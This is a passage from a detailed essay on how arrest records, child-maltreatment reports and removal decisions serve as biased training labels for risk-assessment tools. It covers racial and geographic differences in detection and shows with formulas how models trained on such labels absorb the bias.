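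The victim surveys are strong evidence that racial differences in arrests for violence do not come entirely from policing. The Sentencing Project's *One in Five*, a report critical of racial disparities in the justice system, accepts that higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher rates of offending for certain violent crimes and, to a lesser extent, for property crimes. But the match is not exact. Roehrkasse (2023), in a court brief about DNA databanks, cites a Justice Department analysis in which Black people and Native Americans made up a larger share of those arrested for nonfatal violence than of the offenders whom victims described.

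Even if the racial makeup of arrests matched victims' descriptions of offenders exactly, the arrest records of individual cities could still be biased. Suppose police in one city arrest 60% of Black offenders and 20% of white offenders, and police in another city of the same size do the reverse. If equal numbers of Black and white offenders live in each city, the combined arrests will match the victims' descriptions, although each city's record is badly biased. A match in the combined data shows that Black and white offenders are arrested at equal rates on average, but a judge needs the score to be accurate for the defendant in court.

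### Incident records from 16 states

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* examines how the chance of arrest varies within those averages, using reports that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. These reports describe each incident known to the police, including the offender's race as far as anyone could tell, whether or not an arrest followed. The analysis covers about 3.5 million violent incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. Overall, police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender.

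| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offender and white victim | Arrest rate, white offender and Black victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 67% | 73% | 71% | 71% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% | 22% | 23% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% | 21% | 30% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% | 51% | 51% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% | 49% | 47% |

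The gap is therefore the reverse of the one for drugs. Among men over 30 who commit drug offences, Black men are more likely than white men to end up in the data, but among robbers the police know about, Black robbers are only about half as likely as white robbers to end up there. If a tool's outcome is any new arrest, its labels contain both errors. They could overstate Black reoffending in a city where drug patrols produce most of the arrests, and understate it where most arrests follow reported assaults.

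The last two columns of the table suggest an explanation. When offender and victim are of different races, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders are nearly the same for everything except robbery. Most violence occurs between people of the same race, and the lowest arrest rates for robbery and assault are for incidents in which both people are Black. This looks more like a failure to solve crimes against Black victims than leniency towards Black offenders.

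The data also suggest that police discretion matters for violent crime. Police made an arrest in fewer than 35% of simple assaults in Arkansas and 82% in Vermont. Some states require officers to make an arrest in domestic violence cases, which may explain part of that range, since many simple assaults are domestic. Rape usually leads to no arrest, whatever the offender's race. Even if officers had no choice about whom to arrest, arrests would still depend on whether victims and witnesses cooperate and how much effort detectives make.

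### Memphis and Nashville

Much of the racial gap in arrest rates for simple assault in Tennessee comes from where people live. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in Nashville and its surrounding area, where 57% were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of the state's simple assaults with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders much more.

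A rough calculation shows how this produces a statewide gap. Suppose police in Memphis arrest 26% of offenders of either race, and police elsewhere in Tennessee arrest 54%. The statewide arrest rate for Black offenders is then 0.51 × 26% + 0.49 × 54%, or about 40%. For white offenders it is 0.05 × 26% + 0.95 × 54%, or about 53%. The gap is 13 points, even though no police force in this example treats the races differently. The actual gap in Tennessee was 20 points.

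Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures. Its arrest rate for simple assault was 20%, compared with 43% in the rest of the state, and it had 36% of the state's incidents with Black offenders but 2% of those with white offenders. In South Carolina too, agencies that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders tended to make arrests less often, though the state's gap does not come from a single large city.

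It is unclear why those agencies make fewer arrests. The researchers discuss the "benign neglect" hypothesis, which holds that police put less effort into crimes against Black victims, especially less serious crimes. That would fit the small gaps for murder and rape, which police are under more pressure to solve. Another possibility is that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods distrust the police and are less willing to help them. The files offer little support for this, since police closed cases for lack of victim cooperation equally often across racial groups, but the files contain no other measure of cooperation. Differences in reporting could also matter, because an agency that fails to report incidents that did not lead to an arrest will appear to solve nearly all its cases.

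For label bias, why arrest rates differ matters less than how the difference affects the data. An assault by a man in Memphis is about half as likely to be recorded as an arrest as one by a man in Nashville.

### No single effect of race

The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of race with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. They adjusted for the age and sex of both people, injuries, weapons, whether the two knew each other, the state and the characteristics of the police agency. The odds of arrest for simple assault were about 76% higher for white offenders than for Black offenders before adjustment and about 4% higher after it. For robbery, the difference shrank from about 140% to 27%, and for murder and rape there was no statistically significant difference.

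The model's estimate that race has a small effect on arrests for assault is a single number, and it is meaningful only if the effect is about the same in all the circumstances the model covers. Several earlier studies with similar models reported a small effect and stopped there. To check the estimate, the researchers refitted the model many times on different parts of the data, such as incidents with young offenders or incidents with Black victims. If the model were right, the coefficient for race would have stayed roughly constant.

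The association between an offender's race and arrest changed size and sometimes direction. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but the difference was weaker when the victim was Black, and for rape and simple assault it reversed. For assaults, the coefficient on race was weak or negative in places where nearly all offenders were of one race, and positive in more mixed places. The researchers conclude that such a model can't support causal conclusions about race, so its estimates can't justify adjusting every defendant's label by the same amount to correct for an "effect of race" on arrest.

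*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* describes a study by Lantz and Wenger that used the same FBI data. They too found that incidents with Black offenders were less likely to lead to arrest. They then looked only at crimes that Black and white offenders had committed together, so that the victim, place and police force were the same for both. In those cases, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. People who offend in mixed-race groups may be unusual, but the reversal suggests that the lower arrest rates for Black offenders have more to do with the kinds of incidents involved than with how officers treat individual offenders.

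### Crimes the police never hear about

Incident data include only crimes that the police knew about. According to the National Crime Victimization Survey, victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. If police make an arrest in half of the reported cases, about 20% of all violent crimes lead to an arrest, and the other 80% produce no arrest record that a risk tool could learn from.

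The racial gap in arrest rates could shrink or even reverse once unreported crimes are counted. For simple assault, the arrest rates of 57% for white offenders and 43% for Black offenders would amount to the same chance of arrest per offense if incidents with Black offenders reached the police about a third more often than incidents with white offenders. For robbery, they would have to reach the police nearly twice as often. Some difference in reporting is plausible, because research has found that reporting rates are generally higher when the victim is Black, and 78% of the simple assaults by Black offenders had Black victims. Such a difference could also reconcile the incident data with the Justice Department's finding that Black people make up a larger share of arrestees than of the offenders whom victims describe. Police could arrest a smaller share of the Black offenders they know about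 and still produce that result if they learn of a larger share of the crimes Black offenders commit.

A further complication is that detection rates per crime are not detection rates per person. Risk tools usually predict whether someone has at least one new arrest, and someone who offends repeatedly has many chances to be caught. If each offence leads to arrest with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one arrest after n offences is

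1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q, the chance that an offence leads to arrest, is 20% in one place and 40% in another, people who commit one offence are twice as likely to be recorded as recidivists in the second place. For people who commit five, the chances are 67% and 92%, a ratio of about 1.4. Unequal policing therefore distorts the labels of occasional offenders more than those of frequent ones, and most recidivists who escape arrest will have offended only once or twice. The calculation is only a guide, because some very frequent offenders are unusually good at avoiding arrest. The FBI files do not identify individuals, so nobody can use them to count each person's offences.

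### The missing measurement

Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, review what they call an extensive body of research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They describe several ways biased arrest records could bias risk scores, but report that little research has tried to measure how much bias the records introduce. They also report that most tests of risk tools effectively treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending.

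Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a method for estimating the offences that arrest records miss. The version in Zilka and colleagues (2022) starts with real arrests and uses national surveys to estimate the chance that each kind of offence leads to arrest, given the offender's age, sex and race. If an offence had a 20% chance of leading to arrest, the recorded arrest stands for five offences, so the researchers add four unrecorded ones to the data.

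The researchers then assigned the added offences to people, giving each person a weight of 1 + ωn, where n is the number of times police had arrested that person for the same type of offence. If ω is zero, everyone is equally likely to have committed an unrecorded offence. If ω is 100, nearly all the unrecorded offences are assigned to people with arrests of that type. The researchers then calculated a PSA score for each person. Among people with low scores, Black people had committed fewer estimated crimes on average than white people with the same score. Among people with high scores, the comparison depended strongly on ω, which cannot be determined from arrest records because they do not show who committed the unrecorded crimes.

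## How far reports, findings and removals track maltreatment

Researchers can check arrest records against surveys of victims and offenders. Maltreatment is harder to check this way because young children cannot answer surveys and parents have strong reasons not to answer truthfully. Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, point out that no count of maltreatment independent of child-welfare agencies covers the whole population.

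Most hotline calls never lead to an official finding. According to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), American agencies received 4.365 million referrals, screened in 47.1% of them, and found 532,228 children to be victims. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) reports that hotline staff in Michigan screen in about 60% of calls. Investigators then substantiate about a quarter of the cases that reach them and remove the child in about 3.5%.

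### Who calls

Anyone can report suspected maltreatment, but the law requires some people, such as teachers, police officers and doctors, to do so. According to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*, professionals made over 70% of the reports that agencies screened in during 2023, and police and school staff made more than half of those. Whether a bruise leads to a report therefore depends partly on how many such people see the child. A toddler who stays at home with a parent may see none of them for months, while a family that police visit often is scrutinized each time, whatever the reason for the visit.

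Private callers have their own motives. A parent in a custody dispute can gain from reporting the other parent, whether or not the accusation is true. A grandmother who worries about losing contact with the child may not report serious maltreatment.

An agency's response also varies with who made the report. In the 2017 data that Drake and colleagues analysed, the odds of substantiation were 2.4 times as high for a professional's report as for one from a relative, friend or neighbour, and the odds of removal were 1.7 times as high. These figures adjust for the child's age, sex and race, the type of maltreatment and the income of same-race households in the county. Professionals may see worse cases, bring better evidence or be believed more readily.

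### Injuries in hospital

Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers can compare children with similar injuries before anyone has called the hotline. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* summarises several such studies. In one, Lane and colleagues reviewed the records of children with fractures. Black and Latino children were eight times as likely as white children to get a skeletal survey, a set of X-rays that can reveal hidden or healing fractures, and four times as likely to be reported. These differences remained regardless of the family's insurance or the likelihood that abuse had caused the injury.

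Wood and colleagues studied infants with traumatic brain injuries at 39 hospitals and found that 84% of Black infants but only 67.8% of white infants had a skeletal survey, a set of X-rays used to find hidden fractures. If such fractures were equally common among the Black and white infants who had no survey, doctors would have missed them about twice as often in white infants, because about 32% of white infants and 16% of Black infants went without one. The records could then contain too many unfounded suspicions about Black families and too few justified ones about white families.

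The disparity varies from place to place. Hymel and colleagues examined children with head injuries at 18 sites and found that doctors were twice as likely to evaluate and report minority patients for abuse. But *Health Inequities in Pediatric Trauma* notes that the differences were significant at only two of the sites, and almost entirely among patients whose injuries suggested a low risk of abuse. Doctors seem to agree about the clearest cases, so race can influence their decisions more in the doubtful ones.

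*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment* (Salimi-Jazi, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study, using national data representing 634,309 young people admitted with injuries. After adjustment for socioeconomic factors and the type of hospital, hospitals suspected abuse more often in Black patients and less often in Hispanic patients. These adjustments cannot show how many children in each group had been abused, so the extra suspicion could be accurate, mistaken or some of each. The studies by Lane and Hymel are better evidence of label bias because they take account of how likely abuse was.

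### Drug tests at birth

A positive drug test can bring a family to the child-protection agency's attention within hours of a birth. Typically a hospital reports the mother to the agency, which can then pass the case to police or prosecutors. In *Tens of Thousands of Mothers Were Flagged to Police*, an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom the Marshall Project, Castellano (2026) found more than 70,000 cases that reached police or prosecutors over alleged drug use in pregnancy, and called this a significant undercount.

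In July 2026 the Marshall Project broke down these referrals by race in *Moms of Black babies more likely to be flagged to police* (Castellano, 2026). It reported that agencies in 20 states referred the parents of more than 25,000 Black newborns to police over seven years. In the eight states with data detailed enough to compare with births, Black babies were about two and a half times as likely as white babies to be the subject of a police referral, and in Minnesota about three and a half times as likely. In Oklahoma, agencies referred an estimated one in 11 Black babies.

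These rates count referrals per birth, not per baby exposed to drugs, so they do not show what share of exposed babies were detected. Differences in drug use, testing, doctors' decisions to report and agencies' decisions to call the police could all contribute to the gap. Castellano cites earlier research in which hospitals more often tested Black women at childbirth and more often reported them, but the agencies' data do not show how much each step contributes.

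The investigation provides firmer evidence that the records contain errors. Hospital tests can give false positives up to half the time. Melissa Robinson, a school librarian in Alabama, came under investigation after a false positive for cocaine. In the eight states, agencies sent police more than 14,000 cases involving Black newborns without concluding that abuse or neglect had occurred. A test can also correctly detect a drug that the hospital itself gave the mother. Reason's *Hospitals are giving pregnant women drugs, then reporting them to CPS* (2024) cites a study in which 91% of women who received fentanyl in an epidural later tested positive for it.

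State policy determines what happens after an accurate drug test. CBS News' *How THC tests have landed more than a thousand new mothers* describes women in Idaho who ended up on the state's child abuse registry after testing positive for THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. A mother with the same result might have no finding against her in a state with a different policy. A developer who pooled records from both states would mix two definitions of maltreatment.

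### Fifteen minutes on the phone

A Michigan screener typically spends about 15 minutes on a call. State guidelines set out which allegations meet the legal criteria, and screeners are also expected to judge the risk to the child, but Baron and colleagues write that they still have a good deal of discretion. Whichever way they decide, screeners do not routinely find out what happens to the child, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

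Some of those mistakes are fatal. *Newborn had cocaine in her system. Richmond CPS screened out the report* (Hipolit, 2026) describes a baby girl in Virginia whose urine contained cocaine at birth. The hospital reported it, and the agency closed the report without an investigation. She died of cocaine toxicity a month later. Before her death, her case would have looked the same in data on investigations or findings as a false rumour phoned in by a neighbour.

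Screening rules also change. Agencies screened out more referrals than they screened in during 2022, and the difference widened in 2023. Child Trends says states attributed this partly to new practices among mandated reporters and more consistent screening. A model trained on investigations from before such a change would become out of date even if parents' behavior stayed the same, much as the Chicago arrest models did for people born later.

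### What a finding means

Once a call reaches a Michigan investigator, they have 24 hours to start work, 72 hours to see the child and 30 days to finish. The decision to substantiate depends on interviews with the family, the caller and the police, and sometimes on medical reports. A case can be unsubstantiated because no maltreatment occurred, or because it did and the investigator could not find enough evidence, for example when the child is a baby who cannot describe what happened or a frightened teenager who refuses to.

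Researchers have generally found that an investigation alone predicts later victimisation and poor social and developmental outcomes, whether or not the agency substantiated the report (Drake et al., 2003; Hussey et al., 2005; Kohl et al., 2009; all cited by Drake and colleagues). If substantiation separated maltreated children from the rest, children with a substantiated report should do worse later than children without one. Unsubstantiated cases are therefore poor "no harm" examples for training a model.

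Similar outcomes for children with substantiated and unsubstantiated reports do not prove that most unsubstantiated reports are true. Families under investigation are often poor and under strain, and those conditions could harm a child's development without any maltreatment. Investigators who step in after a finding might also stop the maltreatment, which would bring the two groups' outcomes closer together. Later victimisation is a weaker test when researchers measure it through new reports, because whatever caused the first report may well cause the next.

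Trends in substantiation are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, Finkelhor and Saito (2026) consider whether the long decline in recorded maltreatment could mean that people have become less willing to report it. They note that reports have risen overall, while confirmed cases have fallen. Either more of the new reports are unfounded, or agencies have become more reluctant to confirm them. National totals alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

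Racial differences in substantiation depend on which reports a study includes. Drake and colleagues compared Black and white children in 2.2 to 2.8 million reports a year. After the adjustments described above, Black children's odds of substantiation were about the same as white children's in 2007 (a ratio of 0.99) and 18% lower in 2017. *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals* covers a narrower set of reports, from 2014 to 2023, and finds that Black children's adjusted odds of substantiation were 14% higher. Both results could be right, because physical abuse reported by medical professionals is a small part of a caseload made up mostly of neglect.

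Adjustment can hide a disparity as well as explain one. Drake and colleagues describe a study of one state in which Dettlaff and co-authors found no racial gap in substantiation after adjusting for income and other background facts. A gap appeared only when they added the caseworker's risk score. One explanation is that caseworkers needed a higher score to substantiate a report about a white family than one about a Black family. But the score is also a caseworker's judgement, and if caseworkers scored Black families too low, adjusting for it would create a false gap.

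### Equal risk, unequal removal

The decision to remove a child has the most serious consequences, and in Michigan the investigator largely controls it. A supervisor and a judge must approve the removal, but they rarely disagree with the investigator. Investigators complete a standard form with 22 questions about risk, many of them subjective, and ethnographic research suggests that they often adjust their answers to fit what they already believe.

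Michigan counts a formal placement with relatives as foster care, but an informal one, like the aunt taking in her niece, may never be recorded as a removal.

Removal rates alone cannot show whether investigators treat children in equal danger alike, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a removed child at home. Baron and colleagues addressed this problem by using Michigan's system for assigning cases. The hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices assign most investigations by rotation. Chance therefore largely determines which worker a family gets among calls on the same shift, or among investigations in the same ZIP code and year. The researchers excluded sexual abuse cases and repeat reports within a year because offices assign those differently. This left 206,570 calls handled by 162 screeners and 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators.

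Some investigators remove hardly any children, and the families they visit are typical because cases are assigned almost at random. The share of the children they investigate who face another investigation within six months therefore approximates what the share would be among all investigated children if none were removed. To estimate it, the researchers fitted a line to investigators' removal and re-investigation rates and extended it to a removal rate of zero. They did this separately by race and got 15.5% for Black children and 17.5% for white children.

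The rest is subtraction. The table applies the study's average rates to 1,000 investigated children of each race.

| Per 1,000 investigated children | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 42 | 30 |
| Stayed home and had another investigation within six months | 139 | 164 |
| Would have another investigation if all stayed home | 155 | 175 |
| Removed, and would have had another investigation | 16 | 11 |
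| Removal rate among children who would have another investigation | 10% | 6% |
| Removal rate among the others | 3% | 2% |

The researchers' own estimates, calculated for each investigator and adjusted for place and year, show a wider gap. Among children who would otherwise have faced another investigation, investigators removed 13.4% of Black children and 7.6% of white children. Among children who would not have faced one, the rates were 2.9% and 2.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Across all investigated children, Black children were on average 1.7 percentage points more likely to be removed than white children with the same potential for later maltreatment, a gap equal to half the overall removal rate of 3.4%.

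Screeners were also more likely, by 5 percentage points, to screen in a call about a Black child than one about a white child with the same potential for later maltreatment. From call to removal, the gap in removal rates was 1.1 percentage points, or 55% of the average removal rate of 2%. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of that gap and investigators for the rest.

The overall gap does not depend much on the extended line. Whether every removed child would have had another investigation or none would have, the investigators' gap stays between 1.2 and 2.1 points, because removals are rare. The split between children at higher and lower risk is less certain, because the 16 and 11 in the table are small differences between large numbers, and the estimates of 155 and 175 each have a standard error of about 3.

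Another possible weakness is that an investigator might change what happens at home without removing a child, for instance by frightening the parents or referring them to a class. Baron and colleagues calculated that such effects would eliminate the gap only if contact with investigators lowered the risk for Black children by about 5 points and raised it for white children by about 5, which seems unlikely.

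Among children who would have faced another investigation, white investigators removed Black children at a rate 8.4 percentage points higher than white children, and Black investigators removed Black children at a rate 5.7 points lower. The researchers suggest that investigators may give families of their own race the benefit of the doubt. Most investigators in Michigan are white.

Baron and colleagues argue that Michigan may be failing white children in danger by leaving them at home, because earlier research in the state found that foster care improved schooling and reduced later crime for children on the borderline of removal. They do not conclude that the state removes too many Black children. Even if their argument is wrong, the study implies that removal is an unreliable record of danger. Of the calls about children who would later face another investigation, 8.5% of those about Black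 children ended in removal, compared with 4.5% of those about white children. Removal therefore misses more than nine in ten of these children, and it picks up the Black children nearly twice as often.

The true gap may be wider. A follow-up paper by Baron, Doyle and colleagues, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, found that investigators record a different race from the one families report for 8 to 9% of Black and white children, and that these errors hide around 24% of the disparity in removals.

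### When the yardstick is also a record

The study's measure of "later maltreatment" is another investigation within six months. A new investigation requires someone to call the hotline and a screener to accept the call, so the measure could have label bias of its own.

If people report Black families more readily for the same conduct, some of the Black children with a second investigation would be safe, and investigators would have good reason to leave them at home. That would lower the Black removal rate in the high-risk group and make the racial gap look smaller than it is. Baron and colleagues think any error probably runs in this direction, citing the hospital study by Lane and colleagues.

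The error would be in the opposite direction if people reported Black children less readily than white children in equal danger. More Black children in danger would then count as low-risk, and removing them would wrongly look unwarranted. A second investigation also counts the same whether it is for a filthy kitchen or a broken arm, so if the later harm to Black children were worse on average, some of the extra removals would be justified.

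The researchers found similar gaps when they separated calls by mandated reporters from other calls, when they changed the six-month period, and when they used later substantiation or removal as the outcome instead of re-investigation. These checks make it less likely that one type of caller or one cutoff produced the result, but they cannot rule out a bias common to all the measures, because each begins with a report to the same hotline.

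### The dispute over reporting

Researchers disagree most about the first step. Baron and colleagues cite estimates that 53% of Black children and 28% of white children in the United States experience an investigation by age 18. Mother Jones' *Child Protective Services Investigates Half of all Black Children in California* presents a similar finding as evidence of pervasive racial bias. The rate alone cannot establish bias, because it would also be high if more Black children were in danger.

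Drake and colleagues tried to test whether reporting is biased against Black families by comparing reports with measures that child-protection agencies do not produce. For each measure, they divided the Black rate by the white rate in every year from 2005 to 2019. The ratio for reports was a little under 2. The ratios for child poverty, single-parent families, teenage births and adults without a high-school degree ran from 2 to about 3. Infant mortality, homicide and very premature birth also had higher ratios than reports did, and accidental deaths had a similar one. The researchers argue that reports would have a higher ratio than the other measures if callers were reporting Black families far more often than the danger to children warranted.

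*Understanding Black-White Disparities in Illinois Child Welfare* (2026) compared neighbourhoods across the state in 2021. Agencies received reports on 98.5 of every 1,000 Black children and 51.2 of every 1,000 white children. Adjusting for each neighbourhood's poverty and share of single-parent families reduced the gap from 44.5 per 1,000 to 1.3, which was not statistically significant. When the analysis included only neighbourhoods with at least 300 children of the relevant group, Black children had a lower adjusted report rate than white children.

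On the other side, *An exploratory study of addressing bias for child abuse teams* argues that clinicians often act on "gut-feeling", and so evaluate and report Black and brown families too often. The hospital studies are this side's best evidence, because they compare children with similar injuries. But hospitals make only some of the reports, and a disparity at two of 18 sites cannot account for a national ratio of nearly 2.

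The benchmarks that Drake and colleagues used are also consistent with more bias than they may seem to be. Most reports do not lead to a finding, so the total number of reports depends heavily on how often people report families who have done nothing wrong. The invented figures below resemble the Illinois rates.

| Per 1,000 children | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 20 | 50 |
| Harmed and reported | 10 | 25 |
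| Not harmed but reported | 40 | 70 |
| All reported | 50 | 95 |
| Chance of a report for a child not harmed | 4.1% | 7.4% |

Here harm is 2.5 times as common among Black children as among white children, but reports are only 1.9 times as common, which is the pattern Drake and colleagues found. People report half of the harmed children in each group. Yet a Black family that has harmed nobody is almost twice as likely to be reported as a white family that has harmed nobody. Drake and colleagues acknowledge that all children may be overreported, but comparing overall ratios cannot show that innocent families of both races face the same risk of being reported.

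Adjusting for neighbourhood poverty removes nearly all of the racial gap in reports in Illinois, which is strong evidence that race adds little to the reporting rate once neighbourhoods are equally poor. But the adjustment does not show why poor neighbourhoods have more reports. Hunger, stress and bad housing put children in danger, and poor families also tend to have more contact with police and public services, whose staff must report what they suspect. If this contact also raises the reporting rate, the records have a label bias against poor families, which affects Black children more because a larger share of them are poor.

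Hispanic children are much poorer on average than white children, yet Drake and colleagues found that the two groups have about the same rate of reports and similar rates of physical harm. This is evidence against the idea that poverty leads to reports simply by exposing families to officials, and it fits the view that reports follow harm. The similar report rates could also arise because immigrant families avoid officials, although the low rates of infant death and injury suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

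The two sides also disagree about what happens after a report. Drake and colleagues found that Black children's adjusted odds of removal fell from 21% above white children's in 2007 to 22% below in 2017. Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023), in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, likewise found that investigators remove Black and white children at similar rates once an investigation has begun, and that most of the disparity in foster care comes from who gets investigated. The Michigan study seems to contradict both because it compared children at equal risk. Investigated white children there were more likely than investigated Black children to face another investigation, so similar removal rates would mean that children at equal risk were treated unequally.

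The choice of adjustments also affects the measured gap. Drake and colleagues adjust for income, which removes any part of the gap that arises because investigators react to poverty. Baron and colleagues count that part as unwarranted if the poorer child is in no greater danger. Using less detailed national data, they estimate that the average state's gap among investigators is between 0.3 and 1.7 points, so Michigan is probably not an exception.

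To show that reports follow harm, Drake and others who hold that view would need to measure harm to each child from a source that does not depend on who was watching the family. They would then need to find that harmed children of each race are equally likely to be reported and unharmed children equally unlikely. Records of deaths and serious injuries are the closest to such a source, but these events are rare, and most reports concern neglect. Those who blame surveillance would need cases where families' contact with reporters changed while the danger to children stayed the same, such as a hospital that began testing every newborn for drugs instead of only those whose mothers staff chose. If the racial gap in reports then narrowed while the rates of confirmed drug exposure did not change, that would show that staff discretion had produced part of the record.

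## What a model learns from a biased label

When developers train a tool on arrests or hotline reports, its scores combine how likely a person is to do harm with how likely officials are to record it. A defendant can therefore get a high score partly because he lives where police make more arrests.

### The detection-rate identity

Take all the people in group a who have the same features x. Some of them will reoffend, and police will arrest some of those who do. If police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended, then

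P(Y = 1 | x, a) = d(x, a) × P(Y* = 1 | x, a),

where d(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, x, a) is the detection rate for these people. A well-trained model estimates the left-hand side. The judge wants the last term, the true risk, but arrest data reveal only the product. A score of 25% could mean a 50% risk with half of reoffenders caught, or a 25% risk with all of them caught.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may be healthy or may never have been tested. Similarly, a defendant with no rearrest may not have reoffended, or may have reoffended without being caught.

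If the detection rate d is the same for everyone, scores are too low but still in the right order. Suppose Dale has a true risk of 0.36 and Ray has a true risk of 0.50. If police catch half of all reoffenders, Dale scores 0.18 and Ray scores 0.25. Anyone who knew d could recover the true risks by dividing the scores by it. But if Dale lives in a heavily patrolled district and Ray does not, Dale can score higher than Ray despite his lower true risk.

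| | True risk | Detection rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale, equal policing | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Ray, equal policing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Dale, unequal policing | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Ray, unequal policing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With unequal policing, Dale ranks above Ray even though Dale is less likely to reoffend. This happens whenever detection rates differ by a larger ratio (here 1.5) than true risks do (about 1.4). Differences in policing can easily be that large. For simple assault, the arrest rate in the Nashville area was slightly more than twice the rate in Memphis. If detection rates per person differed as much, a model that included the city could rank a Nashville man above a Memphis man with twice his risk.

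A model can still rank people correctly by risk when detection is unequal. Bekker and Davis describe a case in which the ranking holds because the detection rate depends only on the true risk and rises with it, as when patients with more symptoms are more likely to be diagnosed. Something similar could be true of people who live under the same policing, because frequent offenders have more chances to be caught. But detection also depends on the place, the type of offence and the victim's willingness to call the police. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes a constant detection rate as both the most widely used assumption in this field and the most restrictive.

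False records add a second term. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) give the general formula. Writing p for the true risk and f for the chance of a record when nothing happened, it is

P(Y = 1 | x, a) = d × p + f × (1 − p).

The added term may be small for arrests, but it can dominate in child welfare because most children are not harmed and many reports are unfounded. Suppose one child has a 2% risk of harm, and teachers, nurses and police see the family often, so f is 10%. Another child has a 4% risk, but few officials see the family, so f is 3%. If half of all harm leads to a report, the chance of a report is about 11% for the first child and 5% for the second. A model trained on reports would give the safer child a risk score more than twice as high as the other child's.

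### Removing race from the model

A common response to concerns about racial bias is to leave race out of the tool. The identity still holds without it:

P(Y = 1 | x) = d(x) × P(Y* = 1 | x),

where d(x) is now the average detection rate among reoffenders with features x. Any feature that helps to predict detection, such as an address, can still distort the score.

How much removing race helps depends on why detection varies. In the earlier example of North and South, where 40% of people reoffend and only the patrols differ, a model that includes the neighbourhood gives North's residents a score of 24% and South's 16%. Removing race changes neither score, because race doesn't affect detection within each neighbourhood. The same was roughly true of simple assault in Tennessee, where police within each area arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

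Now suppose officers do treat people differently by race, and catch 60% of Black reoffenders and 40% of white ones in both neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods have equal populations, and nine in ten residents of North and one in ten residents of South are Black. With race in the model, Black residents score 24% and white residents 16%. Without it, everyone in North scores 23.2% and everyone in South 16.8%. The gap between the average scores of Black and white residents falls from 8 points to about 5. White residents of North now score about 7 points higher, because they share an average with their Black neighbours.

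Detailed data make it harder to hide a person's group from a model. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the truth, then created biased labels by adding points to men's scores and subtracting the same number, on average, from women's. They trained a model on the biased labels using the text of essays, letters, transcripts and CVs, but no separate field for gender.

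The bias passed to the model almost in full. Isley and colleagues measured it as the difference in predicted score between versions of the same application altered to look like a man's or a woman's. They proved that, when the error in the labels depends only on gender,

bias in the model = bias with accurate labels + 2b × s,

where b is the average number of points they added for men and subtracted for women, and s is the amount by which the alteration changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. In their data, s was 91%. The model had a bias of 0.67 points against men even with accurate labels, perhaps because the text representation left out relevant facts that are correlated with gender. With b = 2.5, the formula gives a bias of about 3.9 points in favour of men. Almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants.

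The researchers also removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender, but a model could still distinguish men's applications from women's with an AUC of 81%. A model trained on biased scores could therefore still use the gender information that remained.

Court tools usually have far fewer inputs than this, which may limit the problem. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately changed labels in several data sets and tested the resulting models on the original labels. In census data, the other features predicted a person's sex with an AUC of 0.93. The share of high earners whom the model correctly identified differed by 8 percentage points between men and women. This gap grew to 21 points when the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, and to 55 points when they relabelled all of them.

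In the COMPAS data, the features predicted race with an AUC of only 0.69. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled some Black defendants who had no rearrest as rearrested. Even when they relabelled all such defendants, the racial gap in correct "no rearrest" predictions did not change significantly. This is some evidence that a tool trained on racially biased labels cannot easily apply that bias to one group if its features predict race only weakly.

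The bad labels still did harm. The model became less likely to recognise white defendants who stayed free of arrest too, so part of the error spread to them. The experiment also treated the original rearrest labels as correct and tested a bias tied to race. A feature that is only weakly related to race can still strongly predict detection, as a person's year of birth did in Chicago.

### When past arrests carry the same bias

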